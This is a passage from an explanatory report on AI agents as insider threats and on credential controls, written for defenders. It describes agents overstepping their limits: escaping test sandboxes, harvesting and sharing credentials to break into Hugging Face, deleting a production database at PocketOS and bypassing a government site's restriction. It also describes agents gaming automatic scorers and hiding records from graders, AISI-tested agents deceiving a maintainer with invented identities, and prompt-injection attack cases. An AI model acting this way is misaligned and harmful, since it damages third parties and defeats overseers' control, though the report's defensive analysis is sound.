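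The intruder eventually stole a credential that the agent never held, and proper revocation would have stopped him from using it. When he steered the agent, he relied only on the rights that the maintainers had given it. The agent's narrow GitHub permissions didn't help because he could bypass them through the shell and the shared cache. Rizwan concludes that this setup was equivalent to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

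Khan's agent carried out his instruction in every trial, even though it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models in the competition. But Khan was repeating an attack he already knew worked, and the step he asked for, installing a helper program, looks like normal preparation for a coding task. The issue title also went straight into the agent's instructions, whereas the competition placed its text in emails, files and other material the agent had fetched.

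### Will better models solve the problem?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the optimistic case. The evidence is the browsing test, in which no attack got past Opus 5 with its safeguards on. Attacks on the previous release, without safeguards, had succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios. An improvement of that size would deter many attackers who post malicious text and wait.

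However, the safeguards account for part of the improvement, since Opus 5 still failed in 11 scenarios without them. And although no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in such scenarios could still be up to about 2%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

More capable models are not reliably harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack rates with scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI staff drew the same conclusion from the data. In Anthropic's browsing test without safeguards, for example, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. Specific training against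 injection seems to matter more than general ability, but it doesn't always work as intended. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The main argument against optimism is that attackers can retry and adapt, while benchmark attacks are fixed. The jump from 11% to 81% in 2025 came from using different attacks on the same model. Attackers can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another. When Dziemian and colleagues tested the other models with the 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely succeeded on strong ones.

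Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a related problem, in which the user attacks the model directly in conversation. When attackers could build on earlier replies, their success rate rose about ninefold against GPT-5.4, to nearly 25%, but fell against Amazon's Nova models. Someone who plants text in an email sees much less of the agent's response than someone chatting with it, and so may have less to build on.

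Testing agents as companies deploy them would settle more of this than another benchmark would. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on such agents. There are still too few real incidents to estimate a rate. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a foundation that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first on its list for language models.

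On present evidence, the optimists are right that the chance of success per attempt is falling quickly, at least for the best-defended products. But the sceptics are right that the remaining chance still matters for access control. A password check rejects a wrong password every time, and no developer has shown that a model rejects planted instructions as reliably. Priya's firm should therefore assume that anyone who can email her might, on some attempt, send mail as her through her agent.

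## Can an agent misuse its access when nobody is attacking?

An agent can misuse Priya's access even if no stranger contacts it. Suppose she asks it to collect every missing repair estimate by five o'clock, and one contractor's estimates are in a folder that its token doesn't cover. The agent searches the shared drive, finds a key that a colleague once saved in a spreadsheet, and uses it to open the folder. Priya gets her estimates on time, but she never told the agent to use her colleague's key, and the log now attributes the access to him even though he has never opened the folder.

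This agent exceeded its authority because that was a way to finish the task. None of the usual insider motives (greed, grievance, coercion and carelessness) explains what it did, since it has no debts or grudges, nobody threatened it, and its search was thorough. An agent can also exceed its authority by misjudging what the task covers, for instance by treating a live database as a test copy.

### From a shared credential to Hugging Face

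In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Agents running on the two models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August and traced the behaviour back to the spring.

OpenAI ran a private package registry from which agents could install the software components they needed without using the internet. It gave many runs the same credential, which was meant for installing software but also let them leave files in the registry. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using the registry as a message board. They didn't have to break anything to do this, because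 the credential already allowed it.

Over the next two months, agents acquired more credentials.

| Date in 2026 | Credential | How agents got it | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May | Shared login for the registry | OpenAI gave it to many runs | Left each other messages |
| 13 May | One Hugging Face user token | It was already public | Searched for a missing file |
| 26 May | Six Hugging Face user tokens | Found them exposed online | Created a file store on Hugging Face |
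| 26 June | Administrator credential for the registry | Exploited a flaw, starting from the shared login | Set up administrator accounts of their own |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face user tokens | Found them in a public dataset | Posted them for other agents |
| 11 July | Credentials for Hugging Face's live systems | Took them from its servers | Posted them and went further into the company's systems |

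OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in, but both involved the same kind of credential. Hugging Face's systems accepted the exposed tokens, just as the key in the spreadsheet opened the contractor's folder.

By 8 July, agents had got out of their test environment and onto the public internet. Two days later, one of them found the 14 tokens, checked that they allowed writing as well as reading, and posted them on the message board for agents in later runs. Tokens shared this way kept all their rights, unlike properly delegated tokens. One agent running on GPT-5.6 took a credential from the board for a Hugging Face server that another agent had already broken into, and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

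On 11 July, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own commands on its production systems, which serve its customers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers, the programs that process datasets for the site. An agent used the token of one worker's service account to read a stored secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, or groups of machines. The secret let the agent view a cluster as an administrator, at first without being able to change anything.

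OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters, largely by using one credential to reach the next. Access stayed limited where Hugging Face had granted only narrow permissions. Another agent obtained one machine's temporary credential and could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

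### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a chance to stop much earlier. On 27 June, the day after agents obtained the administrator credential for the registry, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the registry to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

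Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this as one of several missed warnings. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

The account does not give the on-call staff's reasoning. One plausible explanation is that they expected a test of hacking skill to produce activity that looked like hacking. Insider-threat practice may have made this mistake easier, because responders to an alarm look for who caused it and tend to stop investigating when the answer is something like "one of our own tests". In this case, the activity came from a legitimate source but was still outside what OpenAI had authorized.

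The agents' heavy traffic made the registry unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorized account, took the registry offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Administrator access had therefore been exposed for about nine days, eight of them after the alert. OpenAI rebuilt the registry, stopped giving new runs the shared credential, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Removing the credential closed one route but did not change what the agents were trying to do, and on 8 July they were leaving messages again, this time in folder names.

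Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, which helped both companies see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the registry's files. A signing key creates tokens that a system will accept, so these agents could make themselves administrators whenever they needed to. A firm can dismiss a human insider and revoke their access, but revoking one agent's tokens would have done little here, because any agent that later found the signing key could use it.

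### What were the agents after?

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat on the test by looking for solutions to their tasks, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes a somewhat different finding by METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI asked to study the agents' behaviour. According to them, the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of meeting on the message board, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they hadn't earned. The two organizations found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

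METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. These transcripts are good evidence for the days of the attack, and I would give them more weight on this narrow point than OpenAI's summary.

Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. Greed is a useful category for human insiders because it points to things a firm can check, such as money trouble or a stake in a competitor. Calling the agents' behavior greed for a high score wouldn't help a defender in the same way. OpenAI's data suggest other things to check for agents, starting with the task.

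In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. Those 198 are 22% of the set but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Time may explain part of that gap, since an agent that finishes quickly has less opportunity to look around, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

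Training can also reward an agent for misusing its access. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. An employer might discover a clerk's past fraud through a background check, but a firm that rents a model has to rely on what the developer publishes about its training and tests.

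Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. In a human insider, this would suggest that he knew he had done wrong and feared the consequences. OpenAI found that the agents aimed these attempts at the automatic graders, and it saw little sign that they were trying to mislead human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The agents hid things from the graders because the graders could mark them down, so there is no obvious reason that a warning notice about criminal penalties would affect this behavior.

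### How much carries over to ordinary use?

OpenAI ran these tests without the protections in its commercial products. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, and the agents lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. The research model, which did most of the damage, had been trained to be persistent, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

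After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the production version of Codex, its coding product, could bring that rate below 1% of the baseline. For example, if half of all baseline runs compromised outside systems, fewer than one in 200 would with the production version. This is a strong reason not to treat the July incident as a forecast for Priya's firm, whose agents also have far easier tasks than ExploitGym's.

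The result is still preliminary, and it comes from OpenAI, whose own product it favors. OpenAI reports the improvement relative to a baseline but not the rate itself. The improvement also depends on the firm using that set-up. A developer who builds an agent directly on a model writes the standing instructions and may leave out the parts that help.

### The PocketOS database

An agent in an ordinary commercial deployment caused a smaller accident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent, working in the coding tool Cursor and reportedly running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the event to 24 April 2026.

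In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored with the volume.

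Crane was angry with both suppliers when he wrote this, but Railway confirms the central facts. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He doesn't name PocketOS, but he prints the same command and partial volume number as Crane, and Tom's Hardware connects the two posts.

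The deletion was possible because the token covered the whole account and included `volumeDelete`, the right to delete storage volumes. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. He says Railway offered no way to limit a token, and he would never have stored this one if he had known what it could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits the process didn't make the choice obvious.

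They may both be partly right. According to Abdelwahab, the narrower tokens were limited to a particular workspace, project or environment. Only OAuth, meant for outside applications, offered finer permissions. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one restricted to production might still have been able to delete the database, even if its owner only wanted to change a web address.

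Railway also protected website and API users differently. It gave people 48 hours to undo deleting a volume on its website, but deleted volumes immediately when the request came through the API. Railway expected those requests to come from scripts that engineers had written in advance. The agent chose its own steps, as a person would, but it used the API, so its deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Before the recovery, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

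When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected, which he calls a confession. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. The explanation does fit the sequence of events, though, and if it is accurate, the agent misjudged what was in scope.

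The agent's instructions also prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The agent violated those instructions but stayed within the token's scope, which was what Railway's system enforced.

### Harm without a borrowed credential

Agents can also cause trouble with only an internet connection, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

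| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

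AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to keep away from real targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

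The one-in-five rate for Mythos 5 shouldn't be read as a general rate of misconduct. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left for them. AISI is also unsure how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic reports a related confusion in its own tests, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

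According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian spending on medicines for an internal test when the government's Medicare statistics site denied it some of the information. On 18 June, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. The government believes the agent saw no personal information.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency its agent had used no private account or password. Better credential controls would therefore not have prevented this access. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

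### Is this just carelessness?

A defender could keep the old list of motives and classify these cases as carelessness. Gardner and colleagues already count unintentional harm as insider threat, and the PocketOS deletion fits that description fairly well. A tired engineer could have deleted the same volume with the same token. A narrower token and a delay before deletion protect against such mistakes by either an engineer or an agent.

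The Hugging Face break-in is much harder to describe as carelessness, because agents searched for tokens, tested them, shared them and used them over several days. Calling it carelessness would also lead the firm to choose the wrong defences. Firms deal with careless staff through training and reminders, and the closest equivalent for an agent is a written instruction. PocketOS had written instructions, and they did not prevent its incident.

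A better comparison is an employee who breaks a rule to get the job done, such as a nurse who borrows a colleague's login because she is locked out of her own. Hospitals know this happens, but they expect the nurse to stop well short of breaking into another hospital's records, because she understands that this would be a crime and could end her career. Developers try to train similar limits into their models, and OpenAI's figures for its production set-up suggest that such limits can work well. But a firm that deploys an agent can't assume it has these limits in the way the firm assumes that an employee wants to stay out of prison.

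Priya's firm should therefore include in its threat model an agent that has no hostile purpose and is trying to finish its work. That agent can do everything its own token permits, plus anything permitted by other credentials it can find, so someone has to search the shared drive for keys before the claims agent finds them.

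## What changes when the credential holder is fast and runs in many copies?

So far Priya has had one claims agent, but her firm could start fifty copies in an afternoon. Each would work faster than she does and keep going overnight. Three of the assumptions about people would then fail together, because the credential holder would act in many places at once, work at machine speed, and leave others little time to step in. The firm needs to know how many harmful actions the copies could complete before it stopped them.

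### Counting harm before containment

A rough estimate takes four numbers:

harm before containment = copies × actions per hour × harmful share × exposure window in hours

The harmful share is the fraction of actions that do damage. The figures below are invented, to show how the numbers combine.

| | One employee | Fifty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 50 |
| Actions per hour, each | 30 | 600 |
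| Harmful share | 1% | 1% |
| Exposure window | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Harmful actions before containment | 2.4 | 2,400 |

Six hundred actions an hour is one every six seconds, which isn't much for software. Together the fifty agents take a harmful action every 12 seconds on average. To hold them to the employee's 2.4 harmful actions, the firm would have to cut them off within about 29 seconds.

The agents also do a thousand times as much work, and a thousand employees with the same error rate would cause the same 2,400 harmful actions. But a firm with a thousand claims handlers has managers and a separate account for each handler, and somebody would probably notice a problem the same day, whereas fifty agents may share one key and have only Priya supervising them.

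The formula doesn't account for how much harm each action does. At PocketOS a single command deleted the production database, and no response time would have prevented that. The share of actions that are harmful also varies. One percent might suit an agent that occasionally makes mistakes, but if a thief holds the credential, nearly every action is harmful. Even one agent taking 600 actions an hour would then take about 50 harmful ones in five minutes.

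### Revocation delay

Suppose the firm detects the first harmful action instantly, but the agents hold one-hour tokens that the claims system will accept until they expire. If the tokens were just issued, the agents can take up to 300 more harmful actions. If detection comes at a random point in the hour, the average is 150.

Five-minute tokens lower the maximum to 25, provided the firm also cancels the refresh tokens that could be used to get new ones. Lowering it to 2.4 this way would require 29-second tokens. Each agent would then need about 125 tokens an hour, and the authorization server would handle over 6,000 requests an hour from this one group of agents.

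Detection takes time too. Suppose the alert arrives after 10 minutes, staff spend 15 minutes deciding what to do and 5 cancelling the grant, and the tokens then remain valid for another hour. At five harmful actions a minute, that allows 450 over 90 minutes, including 300 after staff have finished their work.

If the agents run on the firm's own machines, stopping the programs is a quicker remedy, because a token does nothing unless a program is using it. That doesn't help against an outsider who has copied the token to his own machine.

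Delay in revoking a stolen credential is expensive, even when revoking it is easy. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who found an exposed control page for an agent at METR, a research organization. He asked the agent for the key it used to pay for its AI model, got it, and used it for about three weeks. METR valued the model use at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day.

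### Fifty copies with one flaw

Fifty copies of a model share whatever flaws its training left, so they may all fail on the same input. Such correlated failure is less likely among fifty employees, who have different habits and blind spots.

| | Copies fail independently | Copies fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 39.5% | 1% |
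| Chance of five or more failures | About 1 in 7,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all fifty fail | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

Although the average is the same in both columns, with independent failures the firm would see a small problem every two or three days and could often spot the faulty copy by comparing it with the others. If the copies failed together, the firm would see nothing for months, and then all fifty would go wrong at once, with no healthy copy for comparison.

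An average can also understate the harm done on a bad day. If agents do no harm on 99 days in a hundred but every action they take on the hundredth is harmful, their harmful share is still 1% overall. A 29-second window therefore still averages 2.4 harmful actions, but on the bad day it contains 240.

Separation of duties is also weaker, because it works only if the two approvers decide independently. If one copy of a model proposes a payment and another copy checks it, the second may miss most of the frauds the first missed.

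Real copies probably fall somewhere between the two columns, because they see different material and models usually have some randomness in their output. In a suggestive example from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, an agent running on the research model broke out of its test sandbox on 9 July and took control of the virtual machine around it. Later that night, a second agent on the same model independently did the same thing. Two agents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that separate copies can find the same way out.

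Copies can also fail together because they communicate. Agents in separate runs reproduced a trick for reading files on Hugging Face's servers, and they shared a credential that the trick had exposed. One copy's success therefore made others more likely to succeed, even where they wouldn't have found the flaw themselves.

Mixing models should help, but perhaps less than a firm would hope, because many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues transferred from one model to another still worked. A firm could better estimate its own risk by sending the same malicious email to all fifty agents in a test and counting how many follow its instructions.

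### How fast have attackers' agents been?

Several investigators have timed intrusions in which attackers' agents held stolen credentials. Many of the cases involve ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). Its author put it on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) had named six groups that used it to speed up their existing work.

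The operator gives ARTEX a goal. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* explains that one agent breaks the goal into milestones it can check, and a planning agent assigns short tasks to worker agents. The workers run ordinary hacking tools and record what they find, which prompts the planner to issue more tasks. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to prove their identity. In the fastest case, an agent found a secret and signed in as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was copying data from Azure Key Vault, a service for storing keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that some of the agent's requests failed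 because they named the wrong version of the interface, and that the agent corrected them about 28 seconds later. That article is a sponsored piece by an employee of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that the five minutes come from one case and aren't an average. The secondary accounts disagree on whether the agent was running ARTEX. GitGuardian's article places the case in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed the attack only to agentic software in general. The measurement ended when the copying began, so it shows how quickly the harm started, not how long the secret kept working.

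Google's threat intelligence group reported a larger operation in which a suspected criminal used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to build a group of agents that harvested thousands of credentials. The whole campaign, from planning to execution, took less than six hours. Biometric Update adds that the agents scanned for weaknesses, fixed technical problems and changed their internet addresses without human intervention. The six-hour figure covers the whole campaign, so a defender can't infer from it how long any one credential was in use or how soon its owner could have noticed.

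Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its case in September 2026. Attackers who were already inside a network used agents to explore it, extract credentials from code repositories and gain more rights. According to ITmedia, they combined over 50 known techniques and finished in under ten hours what would normally take two weeks. The speed-up is uncertain because the two weeks are an estimate of normal human work. It is about 34-fold if two weeks means 336 clock hours, and eightfold if it means 80 working hours.

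| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agent begins searching GitHub | Agent begins copying stored secrets | 5 minutes |
| Google | Attacker begins planning | Harvesting campaign has run | Under 6 hours |
| Unit 42 | Attackers are inside the network | Attack work is complete | Under 10 hours |

These times measure different things, and investigators are more likely to publicize an unusually fast intrusion than a slow one, so I wouldn't use any of them as the typical exposure window in the harm formula. They do show that an attacker can finish before a firm's next working day begins.

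GitGuardian's controlled test suggests why the search stage is so short. GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and ran an ARTEX agent on it without a dedicated scanner. In every run where the agent investigated, it started looking for credentials within 13 seconds and found eight of the nine, even when its instructions didn't mention them. The underlying model then declined to use the credentials, which offers some protection, but attackers can choose another model.

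### What happens to the older controls?

Anomaly detection loses several of its usual signals. A stolen application secret produces a valid sign-in, so it doesn't trigger failed-login alarms. In Google's case, the agents worked from inside the victim's own cloud systems, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. Activity at unusual hours is a weak signal when the firm's own agents work all night. Kaoru Yano, a Gartner analyst quoted by ITmedia, doubts that anomaly detection based on human behaviour can remain effective once AI handles large volumes of data. He wants monitoring to consider the business purpose of an action as well as its time and place.

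Speed gives defenders one new clue. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft regards a sudden burst of varied, unusual requests from one source as the best sign of ARTEX. Looking for such bursts should work well at a firm whose staff make a few requests a minute. But Priya's fifty agents would make about eight a second, and a thief's agent working at the same pace as one of them would add only 2% to the traffic. To notice it, the firm would need a separate baseline for each agent, which it can't have if the agents share a key.

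Rate limits still work against password guessing. In October 2026, attackers Microsoft calls Storm-0940 tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that more than 151,000 attempts failed, none succeeded, and lockouts blocked almost 98% of the activity.

The same group also had credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, a software supplier whose backup product connects to many customers' Microsoft 365 systems. It used four of these credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes, or about once every five seconds per credential. That rate would not trigger a limit designed to catch thousands of wrong passwords a minute.

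A limit on actions would do more to contain the harm. If the firm held each of its fifty agents to Priya's 30 actions an hour, it would have nearly ten minutes to cut them off before the expected number of harmful actions exceeded 2.4, but it would give up most of the speed it wanted from them. It could instead let the fifty agents take a combined total of 240 actions before someone has to renew their access, which would limit the expected number of harmful actions to 2.4 however fast they work. The cap has to apply to the whole group, because a separate allowance of 240 for each agent would raise that number to 120.

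Quarterly access reviews can't stop an intrusion that is over in hours. They are useful for removing unneeded rights beforehand and for finding what an attacker left behind. In one ConnectWise customer's system, the security company Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role. The intruders also added new secrets valid until 2028, so revoking only the stolen credential would have left them a way back in.

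That makes manual revocation slower as well as more urgent. GitGuardian's article notes that staff must find out which programs depend on a credential before replacing it, or they may cause an outage. Afterwards they must look for keys, accounts and roles that the intruder created. A firm that handles this through a ticket queue and a weekly change window may leave a known leak open for days. Preparing the list of dependent programs in advance would remove one of the slowest steps.

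OpenAI's response illustrates the work involved. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 registry folders that served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Staff had shut down the research model's workloads by 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Attention, cost and noise

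OpenAI concluded from the incident that other organizations should stop assuming in their threat models that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by how much a human attacker can attend to and coordinate. Agents can pursue several routes at once and build on one another's discoveries. At Hugging Face, the agents installed a script on the compromised servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and developed a system on their message board for resolving conflicts between their actions.

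The lesson also suits OpenAI, which sells AI and recommends more of it for defence. Other evidence suggests that human attention still matters. CrowdStrike studied a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Help Net Security reports that a person steered the agents at key decisions, and that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers went on to act inside nine of the targets. The group reached many organizations easily, but needed human judgement or better luck to get further.

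Some of the speed comes from ordinary automation rather than AI. Huntress noticed that the ConnectWise attackers went through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked like a simple script working from a list. A threat model that allows for fast attackers should therefore include such scripts.

Attackers who use language models must pay for them or get someone else to pay. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole keys for AI services, checked that they worked, and used them to pay for further theft. The attackers Unit 42 described also ran their operation on the victim's AI models. Cost therefore discourages attackers less once they have broken in somewhere. A sudden jump in a firm's AI bill may be the first sign of an intrusion.

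Fast agents also produce a lot of activity that defenders can detect. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. In the key-stealing campaign, agents sent requests to decoy systems that Amazon had disguised as AI services. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which showed Amazon's investigators how the operation ran and whom it had targeted. Even so, the response wasn't quick. The campaign had been running since 3 October when Amazon disrupted it on 5 November.

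Defenders can also use automation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face transcript tested. Such a check prevents harm instead of shortening the exposure window, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent might share its flaws.

A security researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test environment and took customer data from one of WorkOS's internal sales tools, and WorkOS was slow to detect it. The company now runs ARTEX against its own systems to find openings before attackers do.

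Only an automatic system could cut off Priya's fifty agents within 29 seconds, because staff would barely have time to read the alert. The firm would have to let that system act without human approval, and a false alarm would stop all fifty agents mid-task. Whether the firm can accept that depends on what the agents are doing. A reminder to a contractor can wait an hour, but a customer may not be able to wait that long for an agent to finish approving an emergency repair.

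## How do package registries expose agents, and agents expose registries?

The coding agents that help build the website for Priya's firm install software all day, though her claims agent never does. They download it in packages from registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry, and that neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

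An agent that installs a package may run a stranger's code on a machine where a developer keeps credentials. If those credentials allow publishing packages, the stranger can use them to spread code to everyone who installs that developer's packages.

### What installing a package does

When an agent installs a package from npm, npm also downloads the packages it depends on, and the packages those depend on. Nobody at the firm using the agent will have read these indirect dependencies. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, puts the average at about 683 per project.

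Any of these packages can include an install script, a small program that prepares the package for use. For sixteen years npm ran these scripts automatically, so a package's code could run before anyone had used or looked at the package.

Like an agent working in a person's session, the install script runs under the account that started the installation, so on a developer's laptop it can read her keys, the passwords in her project's settings files and any tokens her agent has stored.

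GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm version 12 would run a dependency's install script only if the project explicitly allows it, rather than by default. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, dates the release to 8 July.

Blocking npm installation scripts removes the easiest moment for malicious code to run, but a package's code still runs when a program loads it. An agent that has permission to edit the project's settings can also undo the protection. If an installation fails because npm blocked a script, allowing the script is an obvious way to complete the installation.

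### How many packages do agents install?

The best available estimate of how many packages agents install comes from Bloom Security, a company that monitors agents for its customers. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical endpoint (a laptop or other machine that people work on) and close to 350 on a developer's machine, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*. Neither figure includes dependencies.

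*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that an agent installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day and that an average endpoint runs three agents. At about 0.8 packages a day each, three agents would install about 70 packages a month.

The developer figure is harder to reconcile. Adebayo reports two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, which run five or more agents. Five agents making 2.3 installations each per day would total about 350 a month, but two or three a day for the whole machine would total fewer than 100. The estimate is therefore consistent only if he means two to three per agent.

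Bloom's data cover millions of agents but only dozens of organizations, and companies that buy agent monitoring may use agents more than most. Bloom also gains if the numbers worry people. The totals don't separate packages that are new to a machine from repeat installations of familiar ones, which carry less risk.

Even so, the number of installations matters. Suppose the insurance firm has ten developers, and one installation in 100,000 brings in malicious code (an invented rate). At 350 installations a month on each machine, agents make 42,000 a year, and the chance that at least one is malicious is about 34%. Real infections would be more clustered, because a hijacked popular package can hit many machines within hours and then disappear.

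### Names that models invent

A language model can write the name of a package that doesn't exist. When an agent tries to install that package, the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker then registers the name, the next agent to come up with it installs the attacker's code without getting an error message. Researchers call this slopsquatting.

In the standard measurement, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 answer programming questions with code, then checked whether the packages in the code existed. *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), a blog post by the security company Xygeni, reports that when researchers repeated prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time. An attacker can therefore prompt the models and expect other users to get some of the same invented names.

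Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked their answers against the live registries.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
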